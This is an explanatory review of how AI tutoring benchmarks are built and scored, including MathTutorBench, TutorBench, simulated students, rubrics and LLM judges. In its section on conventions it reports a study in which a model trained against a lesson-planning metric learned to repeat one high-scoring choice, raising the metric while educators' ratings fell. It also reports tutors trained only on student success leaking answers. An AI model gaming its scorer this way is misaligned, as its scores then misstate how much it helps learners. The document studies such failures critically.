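# Out-of-distribution evaluation of AI tutors: how pedagogy benchmarks are built and whether training gains carry over

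## AI tutors, their benchmarks and what out of distribution means

An AI tutor is a language model that plays the teacher in a conversation with a learner. Computer tutors existed before language models. AutoTutor, an early one, worked well, but people had to write its teaching rules, subject knowledge and feedback by hand, as Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) recount in their review, *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* A developer can now make a fluent tutor by giving a general-purpose model a single prompt. Some also train the model on tutoring, then compare this tutor model with its base model, the same model before that training.

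The comparison usually uses a benchmark suite, a set of tasks, each with its own test cases, prompt and scorer. A typical test case, or item, contains a maths problem, a student's wrong solution and the conversation so far, and the model has to write the tutor's next reply. The scorer turns that reply into a number. It can be an answer check, a rubric, a reward model (a model trained to give each reply a quality score), an LLM judge (a general language model prompted to grade replies) or a person.

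Training a model on tutoring often raises its benchmark score. Out-of-distribution evaluation tests whether the improvement holds when the problems, the students or the scoring differ from those in training. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

### Solving a problem and teaching someone to solve it

*Sherpa* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a correct solution that is a poor tutoring reply. A student is working on the function f(x) = tan(b(x − c)), whose graph has vertical asymptotes at 0, 2π and 4π. The student guesses that b is 2π and asks for a couple of approaches to finding b and c, to compare them. The base model, a small open model called Qwen3-8B, replies with a complete derivation of the correct answer, b = 1/2 and c = −π. This gives the student only one method and leaves them nothing to work out. The tutor model trained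 from Qwen3-8B sketches two approaches, stops short of solving for b, and suggests starting with the first. But neither reply tells the student outright that the guess of 2π for b is wrong.

The second reply is an example of scaffolding, temporary support such as a hint or a guiding question that leaves the thinking to the learner. The first is closer to what general-purpose models do by default. Ai2's *TutorMoments* (2026), an evaluation that replays real maths tutoring sessions, traces this habit to training for helpfulness, since a helpful assistant does the hard part for the user. Models told only to tutor well tended to help too much and rarely pushed the student to think harder. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026), in *The learner who does not learn*, describe the missing skill as pedagogical expertise, which goes beyond knowing the subject to knowing how to adapt teaching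 to who the learner is and how far along they are.

Models that solve problems well can still score poorly at tutoring. On *MathTutorBench*, by Macina, Daheim and colleagues (2025), a model specialised for mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, solved 88% of the word problems, but its tutoring reply outscored a human teacher's on only 6% of items, a share called the win rate. *From Solver to Tutor*, by Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), offers a cleaner comparison because it holds solving ability almost constant. It tests two 72-billion-parameter models from the same family, one general and one tuned for mathematics. On follow-up problems, the general model scored 82.2% and the maths-tuned one 83.2%. On tutoring dialogues, the general model scored 58.3 and the maths-tuned one 30.8.

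There is less evidence outside mathematics. In *TrussTutor-Bench*, Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models engineering problems about the forces in trusses, then showed them correct solutions from a student who insisted that the work was wrong. On problems the models had solved, they rejected the correct work in 1.6% to 50% of cases. The study did not test a neutral question for comparison, so it cannot distinguish giving way to pressure from a general tendency to doubt correct work. The leading models were almost perfect at solving problems and checking solutions, which suggests that these technical parts of tutoring no longer limit the best models. *TeachBench* (2026), which measured how much simulated students improved on questions from China's university entrance exam, also found teaching to be a separate ability. Models taught better when students could apply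 knowledge directly than when they had to combine it with a complicated context.

### Three ways to train a tutor model

The simplest method is imitation, or supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects dialogues in which the tutor behaves well, and training adjusts the model to give a higher probability to each of the tutor's turns, given the problem and the conversation so far. The examples can come from teachers or from another language model; Shi and colleagues generated 150,000 dialogues. Imitation teaches a tutor's manner quickly, but the model trains only on conversations that someone else conducted, and it can lose other abilities. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way for comparison, and its accuracy on a set of hard maths problems fell from 75.4% to 66.0%.

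Learning from preferred replies uses pairs of replies in which a person or a model has marked one as better. Training makes the better reply more probable relative to the worse. Some versions train the tutor directly on the pairs, while others first train a reward model on them and then train the tutor to score highly under it. Pairs show the tutor what to avoid, which good examples alone do not, but the method depends on the quality of the pairs and the situations they cover. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues tried it with whole conversations that LLM judges had accepted or rejected. The resulting tutor gave the student the final answer, a fault known as answer leakage, in 35.6% of dialogues, compared with 29.3% for the base model. This was one attempt with one small model, so it is weak evidence about the method in general.

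In reinforcement learning the tutor model has no examples to copy. It tries things and receives a reward, usually in conversation with a simulated student, which is a second language model playing the learner. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues ran eight complete dialogues on each problem, of up to sixteen turns. After each dialogue the simulated student attempted the problem several times, and the share of correct attempts, s, became the main part of the reward. LLM judges also read the dialogue for answer leakage and unhelpful tutoring. If any of them rejected it, the reward dropped by a fixed penalty λ, so that

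reward = s if all judges accept, and s − λ otherwise.

Training then made the tutor's turns more probable in dialogues that scored above the average of their group of eight, and less probable in the others. With λ at zero, the tutor was rewarded only for student success. The student's success rate rose by 36.2 points between the start and end of a dialogue, but the tutor leaked the answer in 89.5% of dialogues. With λ at 1.5, the rise was 21.2 points and leakage fell to 5.4%. With the base model, the rise was 11.3 points and leakage was 29.3%.

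Developers often combine the methods. In *PEARL*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) began with imitation and continued with reinforcement learning. Outside mathematics, *StudentSim* (2026) reports that human experts judged a chess tutor to have improved after reinforcement learning against a trained student simulator. But any tutor trained this way depends on how its simulated student behaves, and *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) found that prompting a model to act as a student reproduces real students' behaviour poorly.

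### In distribution and out of distribution

A distribution is the population that cases come from, together with how often each kind occurs. A test is in distribution when its problems, students, format and scoring come from the same source as the training data. It is out of distribution when it differs from the training data in at least one respect that the tester can name. Naming the difference matters because a tutoring test draws on several distributions at once. These cover the problems and their subject, the learner (a person, a transcript or a simulation), the length of the dialogue, the format of the reply (a single message or a whole conversation) and the scorer. A test can differ from the training data in only one of these, as four tests of maths-trained tutors illustrate.

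| Test | Problems | Subject | Learner | Length and format | Scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, held-out problems | New, same collection | Maths | Same simulated student | Same | Same success measure, new leakage judge |
| Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, MathTutorBench | New collection | Maths | Students in fixed transcripts | One reply to a short dialogue | New reward model |
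| Xu and colleagues, unseen student types | New, same collection | Maths | New preferences, same student model | Same | Same |
| Shi and colleagues, own benchmark | New collection | Maths | Same kind of invented pupil | Same | LLM judge, with reference replies from nearly the same process as the training data |

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues call their first test "in-domain" and their second "out-of-domain". Xu and colleagues call their unseen student types "out of distribution". Both uses are legitimate, but the tests differ greatly in how much is new. In the *Sherpa* test, only the kind of help that the simulated student responds to has changed, and the problems still come from the same collection. Neither "out-of-domain" nor "out of distribution" means here that the tutor works in other subjects.

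Chang and colleagues tested their tutor more thoroughly than most. It beat its base model by 13.3 points under the scorer that matched their training and by 15.1 points under an outside LLM judge. With two other simulated students, the gains were 11.0 and 14.9 points. Teachers who did not know which model was which also preferred it to the base model. This is good evidence that the gain does not depend on one simulator or one judge. But all the tests were in mathematics, and separate checks cannot show whether the gain would hold if the student, the scorer and the subject all changed together.

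### Two things called transfer

When a tutor model does well under new conditions, papers often say that its gains "transfer". Educational researchers use the same word when a person applies what they have learned to a new situation, so the two meanings need separate names.

Carry-over is how much of a tutor model's gain over its base model remains under conditions the tutor was not trained on. In the *Sherpa* experiment, the share of problems that simulated students answered correctly was 20.5 percentage points higher after working with the tutor model than with the base model, averaged over all seven student types. For the three types absent from training, the gain was about 17 points. Most of the gain therefore carried over to new student preferences when everything else stayed the same.

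Learner transfer is a human learner's success on new problems without the tutor. The *Sherpa* figures don't measure it, because the learners were language models and, after each lesson, they were given the same problem the tutor had just discussed, with the conversation still in their context. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues report success rates with the same limit, and they point out that real learning calls for a delayed test of whether the student can apply the topic later. Such tests are rare. Of the 88 studies that Adak and colleagues coded, ten measured learning in people and one tested transfer or delayed retention.

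How much of a tutor model's training gain carries over to a new benchmark does not show how much the model helps pupils learn, or vice versa. A model might keep its whole gain on a new benchmark without making pupils any better at next week's homework. Another might help pupils at one school with one syllabus but lose its advantage when the subject changes.

### Conventions

The builders of a suite have to decide what good teaching looks like before they can score it. A convention is a rule of good tutoring, such as never stating the answer, that they build into the items or the scorer. Macina and colleagues list four principles behind their suite, each supported by research. The tutor should be correct, scaffold instead of giving the answer away, let students correct their own mistakes, and avoid overloading them. Problems arise when a scorer applies such a rule to every student at every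 moment. Ai2 objects that most tutoring benchmarks reward one behaviour, such as always offering a hint, whether or not it suits the student's understanding at that point.

Benchmarks also differ in how much of the solution a tutor may reveal. The preference data behind the MathTutorBench scorer penalize replies that contain part of the reference solution. The simulated students of Xu and colleagues accept partial solutions and refuse only the final answer, and one type responds only when the tutor demonstrates a step. A reply that gives part of the solution could therefore succeed with these students but score poorly on MathTutorBench.

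Something like this seems to have happened to SocraticLM, a tutor model trained on dialogues full of guiding questions. On MathTutorBench, its win rate for scaffolding was 39%, against 6% for its base model. On the benchmark of Shi and colleagues, it scored lower than the base model (18.5 to 23.6). Its scores by teaching principle were slightly higher for questioning (27.3 to 25.5) but much lower for explanation (25.0 to 41.7) and for modelling, which means showing how something is done (21.0 to 34.5). Most likely, training taught SocraticLM to ask questions, and questions earn more credit on MathTutorBench than on the other benchmark. The prompts and items also differed, so this is a guess.

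The central worry about these benchmarks is that a score can rise because the tutor teaches better or because it has learned what the scorer rewards, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone. Both can also happen at once, since a model that learns to hold back answers may score higher and also help some students.

Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz found a case in which an automatic metric rose while educators' ratings fell. Their task was lesson planning across a range of subjects, in which a model reads a description of a learner and designs a sequence of five activities. The metric scores each choice in the plan against the learner's situation and averages the results. The researchers trained an open model on the cases where a leading tutor had scored worst. On those cases, the average metric rose from +0.05 to +0.42, while the ratings of 31 trained educators, who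 did not know which plans came from the trained model, fell from 4.46 to 3.03. Ratings of unaltered plans did not change, so the educators had not simply become stricter.

This happened because the metric judges each choice separately and averages the scores. The highest-scoring plan therefore repeats the single best choice in all five activities, as if the learner learned nothing along the way. The trained model produced that plan in every case, including for learners outside its training set, so a test that used new cases but kept the old metric would have counted the training as a success.

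## Building the test items

Anyone who builds a tutoring benchmark can repeat the mistake in the lesson-planning metric, because they have to divide teaching into pieces small enough to score. Before collecting any replies, they decide where the dialogues come from, how much of each conversation the tutor model writes and which cases to keep, and these decisions limit what the score can mean.

### Where the dialogues come from

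Records of real tutoring are the most direct source of test items. Bridge, a dataset of 700 snippets from online maths lessons, pairs replies by novice teachers with an expert's revision of each. Ai2's *TutorMoments-Preview* uses 520 moments that experienced teachers picked from real sessions. Such records contain what students really type, but also what the original tutor had already said, so the model has to continue someone else's lesson.

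Macina and colleagues built MathTutorBench on two datasets, Bridge and MathDial, because they wanted one-to-one conversations in middle-school maths with a human teacher. They left out a set of classroom transcripts because it had too many speakers. They write that the benchmark uses only data from real teachers. This is true of the teachers' turns, but many of the students are language models, since the teachers in MathDial's roughly 2,900 conversations were talking to simulated students.

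Experts can also write the conversations themselves. For TutorBench, a benchmark from the company Scale AI, subject experts wrote the opening questions. According to Scale's launch post, *TutorBench* (Siegel, 2025), a language model helped draft the later turns, which experts then edited. This method can cover any situation the experts think of, but the students in these conversations tend to be articulate. In one biology item about the Calvin cycle, the student picks the wrong answer after working through three of the four options and giving mostly sound reasons, which is much more reasoning than most teenagers would type into a chat.

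Some benchmarks start from material other than conversations. *TutorCaseBench* (2026) turns published case studies of students with learning and behavioural difficulties into 923 dialogues covering five types of challenging behaviour. *TeachBench* is organised around a syllabus. *PEBBLE*, a small benchmark for science and maths subjects, builds its items from templates and includes paraphrased versions, to guard against the questions having appeared in a model's training data.

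### One reply or a whole conversation

MathTutorBench and TutorBench both give the model a fixed conversation and collect only its next message. Every model therefore responds to the same student at the same point, and the test is cheap to repeat. Running all of MathTutorBench on GPT-4o-mini cost Macina and colleagues less than three dollars. The drawback is that neither benchmark tests how a model handles the results of its own earlier replies.

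In an interactive test, the conversation continues, usually with a simulated student. *PEBBLE* scores every turn in 240 simulated conversations per model and subtracts points for too much help. *SIT-Eval* (2026) also evaluates each turn, using an LLM judge that checks twelve rules and must give a reason for each verdict. It tested several specialised models from MathTutorBench, along with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. None scored above 47%, even with explicit instructions.

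Tutors are harder to compare on interactive tests because they rarely face the same situation after the first turn. A tutor that opens with a difficult question may get a confused answer, which makes the rest of its conversation look worse than that of a tutor that opened with an easy question. The result also depends on how realistic the simulated student is.

### The seven tasks of MathTutorBench

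MathTutorBench has seven tasks in three skill groups: maths expertise, understanding the student, and teaching.

| Task | Skill group | Source | Items | What the model writes | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem solving | Maths expertise | GSM8K | 1,319 | A worked solution | Correct final answers |
| Socratic questioning | Maths expertise | GSM8K | 1,319 | A list of guiding questions | Word overlap with reference questions |
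| Solution correctness | Student understanding | StepVerify | 2,004 | Yes or no | F1 |
| Mistake location | Student understanding | StepVerify | 2,004 | The number of the first wrong step, or 0 | Micro F1 |
| Mistake correction | Student understanding | StepVerify | 1,002 | A corrected solution | Correct final answers |
| Scaffolding | Teaching | MathDial and Bridge | 1,150, plus 327 hard | The teacher's next turn | Win rate |
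| Instruction following | Teaching | MathDial and Bridge | 1,150, plus 327 hard | The next turn, under a detailed prompt | Win rate |

MathDial took its problems from GSM8K, a widely used collection of school word problems. StepVerify takes students' wrong solutions from MathDial and marks the first wrong step in each. So although the suite has four source datasets, most of its problems originally come from GSM8K, and they are similar to what a tutor model trained on GSM8K has already been trained on.

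One of the paper's examples can supply an item for every task. Margaret is making sandwiches on mini croissants for a committee of 24 people, two sandwiches each. The croissants cost $8 a dozen. She needs 48, or four dozen, so she will spend $32. A student correctly works out that there are 48 sandwiches, then assumes each one takes two croissants. The student therefore counts 96 croissants, or eight dozen, and answers $64.

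The problem-solving and Socratic questioning tasks both give the model only the question about Margaret. For problem solving, it has to reach the answer, $32. For Socratic questioning, it has to write a list of guiding questions, such as how many sandwiches she needs and how many dozen croissants that makes. The scorer compares the wording with a reference list, so a good question worded differently scores low. Seven of the eight models in the original test scored between 0.29 and 0.35 on this task, too narrow a range to separate them well. Neither task involves a student, so both measure how well a model prepares to teach more than how well it teaches.

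The next two tasks include the student's solution. For solution correctness, the model has to say that the solution is wrong. For mistake location, it has to answer 2, because the student's second step introduces the extra croissants. For mistake correction, the model gets the conversation containing the wrong answer and still has to reach $32, which tests whether a student's confident error misleads it.

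The scaffolding task is the first in which the model teaches. Its prompt describes the model as an experienced teacher who replies "in a useful and caring way", in at most two sentences. A reward model then compares the reply with what a human teacher wrote at the same point in the conversation. The instruction-following task uses the same conversations with a longer prompt that specifies guiding questions, small steps and only one question per turn.

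The human teacher told this student that Margaret needs four dozen croissants at $8, which left only the multiplication 8 × 4. The teacher did not mention that each sandwich takes two croissants, which was the point the student had got wrong. Given the longer prompt, SocraticLM generated a reply that confirmed the number of sandwiches and included a question about how many croissants each one needs. The teacher's reply was easy to beat, so a high win rate against the human teachers is less impressive than it sounds, especially as some of them were novices.

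Macina and colleagues put dialogues of up to four utterances in the main set and longer ones in the "hard" set, which averages 5.78 turns. No conversation exceeds ten turns. They conclude from the lower win rates on the hard set that tutoring gets more difficult as a dialogue goes on. That is plausible, but the two sets may also differ in their mix of Bridge and MathDial. The teachers' replies may also be better later in a conversation, which would lower the win rate even if the model's replies stayed just as good.

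For the two diagnosis tasks, a builder should also check what a model would score without reading the student's work. Half of the solutions in the correctness task are wrong, so a model that called every solution wrong would be right half the time and find every error, for an F1 of 0.67. Only two of the eight original models did better: Llama 3.1 70B with 0.71 and LearnLM-1.5-Pro, a Google model adapted for education, with 0.75. If the location task has the same balance, a model that always answered 0, for no mistake, would score 0.50. Only the same two models scored higher, with 0.56 and 0.57. These scores don't show whether the other six had any diagnostic skill.

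### What models have scored on it

In the original results, from early 2025, LearnLM-1.5-Pro solved 94% of the problems and won 64% of the scaffolding comparisons, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 88% and won 6%. Macina and colleagues describe a trade-off between subject expertise and teaching. LearnLM fits that view poorly because it had the best solving score and tied for the best scaffolding score with Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest general model in the test, which solved only 60% of the problems. On the longer dialogues, Llama's win rate fell to 45%, while LearnLM's was 66%.

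The prompt also had a large effect. The model listed as GPT-4o, which was GPT-4o-mini according to the paper's appendix, won 50% of comparisons with the simple prompt and 82% with the detailed one. SocraticLM won 39% with both. Changing the prompt alone can therefore move a score by 32 points, so comparing a tutor model with its base model means little unless both had the same prompt.

The leaderboard that Macina and colleagues maintain still listed only the eight original models in a copy from March 2026, so newer scores have to come from other researchers' papers. In *OmniEdu*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained open models for school subjects and tutoring and tested them alongside recent commercial models. Xu and colleagues ran the suite on their *Sherpa* tutor and its base model.

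| Model | Scores from | Scaffolding win rate | Hard scaffolding win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Macina and colleagues | 6% | 5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Macina and colleagues | 64% | 45% |
| LearnLM-1.5-Pro | Macina and colleagues | 64% | 66% |
| Qwen3-8B, before Sherpa training | Xu and colleagues | 33.1% | 32.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, after Sherpa training | Xu and colleagues | 72.0% | 67.3% |
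| GPT-5.4 | Liang and colleagues | 6.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Liang and colleagues | 10.5% | 17.6% |

The largest OmniEdu model, with 27 billion parameters, reached 78.7% on the main scaffolding set, up from 57.2% before training. Its training data included about 2,900 examples from MathTutor-v6 and some from StepVerify and Bridge. Liang and colleagues removed any example that overlapped with their final tests, but the model was still trained on material very close to the benchmark's own.

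In the table, a 3-billion-parameter model from 2024 scores far above GPT-5.6 Sol, probably because the newer GPT models write fuller replies that include part of the solution, which this scorer penalizes. The rows also don't form a reliable single ranking. Xu and colleagues changed the rules for where a reply stops, which can matter a great deal when the prompt allows two sentences. Liang and colleagues may have tested the four GPT models on a small sample, because those models' percentages match whole numbers of items out of 95 and 51 but are impossible with totals of 1,150 and 327. Comparisons within a row pair, such as Qwen3-8B before and after training, are much safer than those between papers.

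### TutorBench

*TutorBench* (Srinivasa, Che and colleagues, 2025) has 1,490 items in physics, chemistry, biology, calculus, statistics and computer science, at the level of American high school and Advanced Placement courses. The experts who wrote the questions had at least a bachelor's degree in the subject and experience of tutoring or working in it.

The items cover three situations. In some, a student has read an explanation and asks a follow-up question, and the tutor has to explain again in a way that fits the confusion. Others contain a wrong solution that needs feedback, or a half-finished one whose author needs a hint. For each item, an expert wrote an ideal reply and derived a list of pass-or-fail criteria from it. There are 15,220 criteria in total, between 3 and 39 per item. An important criterion has a weight of 5 and a minor one a weight of 1. A serious fault, such as revealing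 the answer when the student asked for a hint, has a weight of −5. An LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4, decides which criteria a reply meets, and

item score = sum of the weights of all criteria met ÷ sum of the positive weights.

In one statistics item, a student is partway through calculating the mean and standard deviation of study hours in a class of 30, and the tutor has to offer a hint. The criteria include 5 points for explaining that the square root of the variance gives the standard deviation in the original units, 1 point for clear formatting, and −5 for revealing the final answer, 2.74. If these were the only criteria, a hint that included the explanation but lacked clear formatting would score 5/6, or 83%. Adding the answer would reduce the score to zero. But a short question asking the student to check the mean would also score zero, because it meets neither positive criterion.

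That is a problem for tutors that proceed in small steps. Srinivasa and colleagues also tested ChatGPT's study mode, which OpenAI designed with teachers to encourage deeper learning. It scored 46.9%, compared with 55.3% for plain GPT-5. The researchers say it scored lower because it often gave a partial answer and ended with a question, which earns little credit on the benchmark, and because even its complete answers were shorter and met fewer criteria. They accept that TutorBench is unsuited to partial replies, and they left study mode out of the main ranking.

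At launch in September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score at 55.65%, just ahead of GPT-5 at 55.33%. The paper and the leaderboard both list Gemini 2.5 Pro first, but Siegel's post swaps the two scores, and that version still circulates. The difference is smaller than the margin of error, which is about one point on each score.

Muse Spark leads Scale Labs' 2026 *TutorBench* leaderboard with 68.6%, followed by GPT-5.4 Pro with 56.6%, then Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 with their launch scores. Several later models scored lower than those two, including Gemini 3.1 Pro (53.0%), Claude Opus 4.6 (53.7% in its best setting) and GPT-5.2 (53.5%). These models are stronger than their predecessors at most other things, so a lack of general ability does not seem to be holding the scores down. The length and completeness of replies may matter more. Muse Spark's 12-point lead is far too large to be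 chance, but it could come from better tutoring or from replies that cover more of the checklist.

Liang and colleagues report the latest scores, 46.3% for GPT-5.4 and 51.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The ten-point gap between their GPT-5.4 score and Scale's GPT-5.4 Pro score may come from the different model versions, a different judge or a different selection of items. At launch, Scale had released only a sample of the benchmark.

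### What filtering does to later comparisons

TutorBench is hard partly by design. Its builders ran five leading models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Maverick) on every draft item and kept only the items on which at least three of the five scored below 50%. This filter removes items that every model handles well, which cost money to run and do not separate good tutors from bad ones.

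But the filter also lowers the absolute scores. Scale Labs interprets the 55.7% score at launch to mean that even the strongest model fails nearly half of the essential tutoring criteria, though this is true only for items chosen because models did badly on them. We can't tell from these scores how often the same model would fail an ordinary student. Even a rough estimate would require knowing what share of draft items the filter removed.

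Filtering also puts the models used for it at a disadvantage. Suppose six equally good tutors each fail half of the draft items, independently of one another. If the builder runs five of them and keeps the items that at least three fail, each of the five will fail 69% of the remaining items, while the sixth will still fail 50%. The sixth looks much better only because it wasn't used to select the items. The gap is smaller for real models because they tend to fail the same items, and it would disappear if they all failed exactly the same ones. Still, Gemini 2.5 Pro finished level with GPT-5 on items chosen partly because Gemini failed them, so it might well have led on an unfiltered set.

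This filtering distorts a measured training gain most when the base model was one of the filter models. Suppose a developer trains Llama 4 Maverick into a tutor and compares the two on TutorBench, whose items were selected partly because Maverick did badly on them. If training changes which draft items the model fails without reducing their number, the tutor will still score higher than its base, and the developer will report a gain that came from the selection. Using a base model outside the filter group avoids most of this problem, although a close relative of a filter model may share its weaknesses. It is safer to keep an unfiltered random sample of the draft items as well and report the gain on both sets.

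A low score can also mean that the item is bad. If an expert's criteria are eccentric, or require an explanation that no sensible tutor would give at that point, most models will fail and the filter will keep the item. Builders who filter for difficulty therefore need someone to reread the items that remain, ideally a teacher who did not write them.

### What images add

Students often send a photo of their work. More than half of the TutorBench items (828) include an image of handwriting, a diagram or a screenshot. Most models scored a little lower on these than on text-only items. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 57.1% on text-only items and 54.5% on items with images, and GPT-4o scored 39.1% and 33.7%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly better with images. But the two groups contain different questions, so the difference in scores doesn't isolate the added difficulty of reading an image.

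*MMTutorBench* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) has 770 items drawn from 292 YouTube maths videos in which someone solves a problem by hand. Gemini 2.5 Pro found the moments where a learner would be likely to get stuck, and people checked them. Each item stops at one of these moments, and the model has to identify the key idea, name the operation it calls for and carry out the next step without finishing the problem. Models scored lower when they were given only a text version of the images, because the conversion lost the layout and the diagrams. A text-only benchmark may therefore miss information that a tutor would use.

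Replies earn one point for each of six criteria they meet. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest among the models, with 4.69 out of 6, while human experts scored 5.85 on a subset. The best open model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, scored 3.40. Gemini helped choose the items, which could have raised its score. The handwriting also comes from a presenter who knows what to do next, so the items show a correct solution that stops halfway. They test how a model helps someone who is stuck, but provide little evidence of how it handles a mistake like the student's 96 croissants.

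### What each kind of item leaves out

An item with a checkable answer is easy to score exactly, but it doesn't fully test teaching, since a model can locate the student's error in step 2 and then tell the student the answer. Multiple-choice items come a little closer because the model has to recognise a good response. *TutorCaseBench* contains 2,537 of these and 1,560 items where the model writes its own reply. Models were better at choosing a strategy than at putting one into words for a particular student, so multiple-choice scores alone would have overstated their ability. Even the best model met the criterion in only 55.8% of the written cases.

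A single written reply shows whether a tutor can produce a good sentence at a given moment, but not how a lesson develops. "How many croissants does each sandwich need?" is a fine question, but the item ends before the student answers "two". A tutor that would then repeat the question gets the same score as one that would try another approach. Such an item also can't show whether the tutor gives less help as the student improves, or stops at the right time. It can underrate a tutor too. Study mode, for example, lost credit for leaving out help that it may have been saving for the next turn.

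Yang and colleagues found a weakness of this kind when they extended some of their items to several turns. GPT-5 still understood the problem as the conversation went on, but it gave away more of the solution. Between the second and third turns, its score for identifying the key idea rose slightly, from 0.87 to 0.91, while its score for keeping to the current step halved, from 0.18 to 0.09. The latter score was zero when students asked for a deeper justification.

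Whole conversations can reveal this, but they make it harder to tell what went wrong. If the student is still wrong after twelve turns, the cause may be a bad hint in turn 3, a simulated student that ignores hints, or a problem that was too hard. Most of these conversations also cover one problem in one sitting, so they don't test the separate ability to use what the tutor learned about a student last month. LongTutor, one of the benchmarks in the OmniEdu tests, is an attempt to measure that ability.

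## Scoring open-ended tutoring

A benchmark item that asks a model to write to a student has no answer key, because two good teachers often say different things to the same student.

### Why word overlap fails

An old, inexpensive method is to count the words and short phrases that a tutor's reply shares with a teacher's reply to the same student. BLEU, a common metric of this kind, comes from machine translation. It is less suited to tutoring because good tutoring replies often differ in wording, while good translations of a sentence tend to be similar.

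In the croissant problem, SocraticLM's question about how many croissants each sandwich needs shares few words with the human teacher's reply, so it would score close to zero. A reply that copied the teacher's sentence but changed "4 dozens" to "8 dozens" would earn a high score even though it confirmed the student's mistake. Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues (2024) note in *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation* that even a reply as empty as "Hello" can inflate such metrics.

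### Labelled criteria

Another approach is to list what a good reply does and have people check each reply against the list. Maurya and colleagues combined the criteria of four earlier studies into a list of eight. They applied it to MRBench, a set of 192 maths dialogues from Bridge and MathDial that stop just after a student's mistake. Each dialogue has replies from seven language models and a human expert, and the 60 from Bridge also have one from a novice tutor, which makes 1,596 replies. For most criteria the label is "yes", "to some extent" or "no". The table shows how often four of the tutors earned the best label.

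| Criterion | What the labeller decides | Novice | Expert | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake identification | Does the reply recognise a mistake? | 43% | 76% | 94% | 94% |
| Mistake location | Does it point to where the mistake is? | 17% | 63% | 84% | 84% |
| Revealing the answer | Does it keep the final answer back? | 80% | 91% | 53% | 81% |
| Providing guidance | Does it give correct, relevant help? | 12% | 67% | 76% | 77% |
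| Actionability | Is it clear what the student should do next? | 2% | 76% | 46% | 74% |
| Coherence | Does it fit what the student said? | 50% | 79% | 90% | 92% |
| Tone | Is it encouraging? | 90% | 92% | 38% | 16% |
| Human-likeness | Does it sound natural? | 35% | 88% | 90% | 91% |

Labels like these show what kind of tutor a model is. GPT-4 nearly always noticed the mistake but gave away the answer in 47% of its replies. The novices usually withheld the answer, but only one of their 60 replies made clear what to do next. A low leakage rate is therefore not evidence of good teaching, since a reply like "That was a good try" doesn't reveal the answer but doesn't help the student either.

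Ranking tutors requires combining the eight labels, and the ranking can depend on how much weight each one gets. If every criterion counts equally, the human expert meets 6.3 of the eight on average and Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 language model, meets 6.1. Without the criterion for an encouraging tone, Llama scores higher, meeting 5.9 of the remaining seven to the expert's 5.4.

Petukhova and Kochmar (2026), in *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation*, object to equal weights for this reason and because equal weights produce many ties. In one of their examples, a student is trying to name a five-sided shape. A Claude Sonnet reply prompts the student in a neutral tone to recall the prefix, while the expert's reply is more encouraging but gives away part of the answer. Both replies meet seven criteria, so they tie under equal weights. Petukhova and Kochmar weight actionability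 at 0.5 and tone at 0.05, which puts the Sonnet reply ahead.

They chose those weights by judgement, then had four people compare replies directly. The four agreed on six priorities, ranking factual correctness first, identifying the mistake second, scaffolding third and withholding the final answer fifth. They also agreed that the tutor should give the solution when the conversation shows that scaffolding has not worked, an exception that a plain count of criteria cannot represent.

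### How far human raters agree

Researchers check automatic scorers against human judgement, so it matters how consistent that judgement is. They usually measure agreement with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The MRBench labellers reached 0.71. All four had postgraduate degrees in computer science. Maurya and colleagues did not require teaching experience because they thought a potential user of a tutor could judge its replies. They trained the labellers with a shared guide, which makes labels more consistent but can also teach everyone the same convention. High agreement among trained labellers therefore does not show that teachers would agree with them.

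Raters agree much less when the replies they compare are similar in quality. Petukhova and Kochmar's raters agreed perfectly on 22 pairs with clearly different scores, but kappa fell to 0.62 on 64 pairs with similar scores. Agreement can be even lower for whole conversations. In *PATS* (2026), a study of tutors that adapt to a student's personality, educators recruited online compared 200 dialogues, with a kappa below 0.2. The researchers then hired four expert teachers through professional channels for a further comparison.

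Raters sometimes disagree about teaching itself. In *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?* (2026), teachers of English as a foreign language rated automatic comments on students' essays. When the researchers reviewed disagreements with them, each teacher stood by their own rating and gave a reason. The teachers' ratings also showed no significant overlap, comment by comment, with students' reactions to the same feedback. Averaging more teachers' ratings would give a steadier estimate of what teachers think, but it would not show what students find useful.

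### Rubrics and LLM judges

A rubric turns a criterion into an instruction for a rater. Google's *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (2024) asked people to judge whole conversations against statements such as "The tutor does not give away answers too quickly". A person or language model using this rubric has to decide what "too quickly" means for the particular student.

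An LLM judge usually receives the rubric and the conversation in a single prompt. The judge used by Shi and colleagues also receives the tutor's original instructions and a reference reply, which the prompt describes as an example of effective teaching. A reference can help a judge identify what a reply lacks, but it may also lead the judge to mark down a good reply for taking a different approach, which is also a problem with word-overlap scoring.

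Early results for LLM judges in tutoring were poor. Maurya and colleagues tested Prometheus 2, an open model built for evaluation, and Llama 3.1 8B. On most criteria, the models' labels correlated negatively with human labels, though the study tested only one prompt and two small models. Petukhova and Kochmar later tested four prompts on GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, using 337 pairs of replies that people had compared. The judges picked the same reply as people in 58% to 66% of cases, and combining all three models raised agreement only to 67%.

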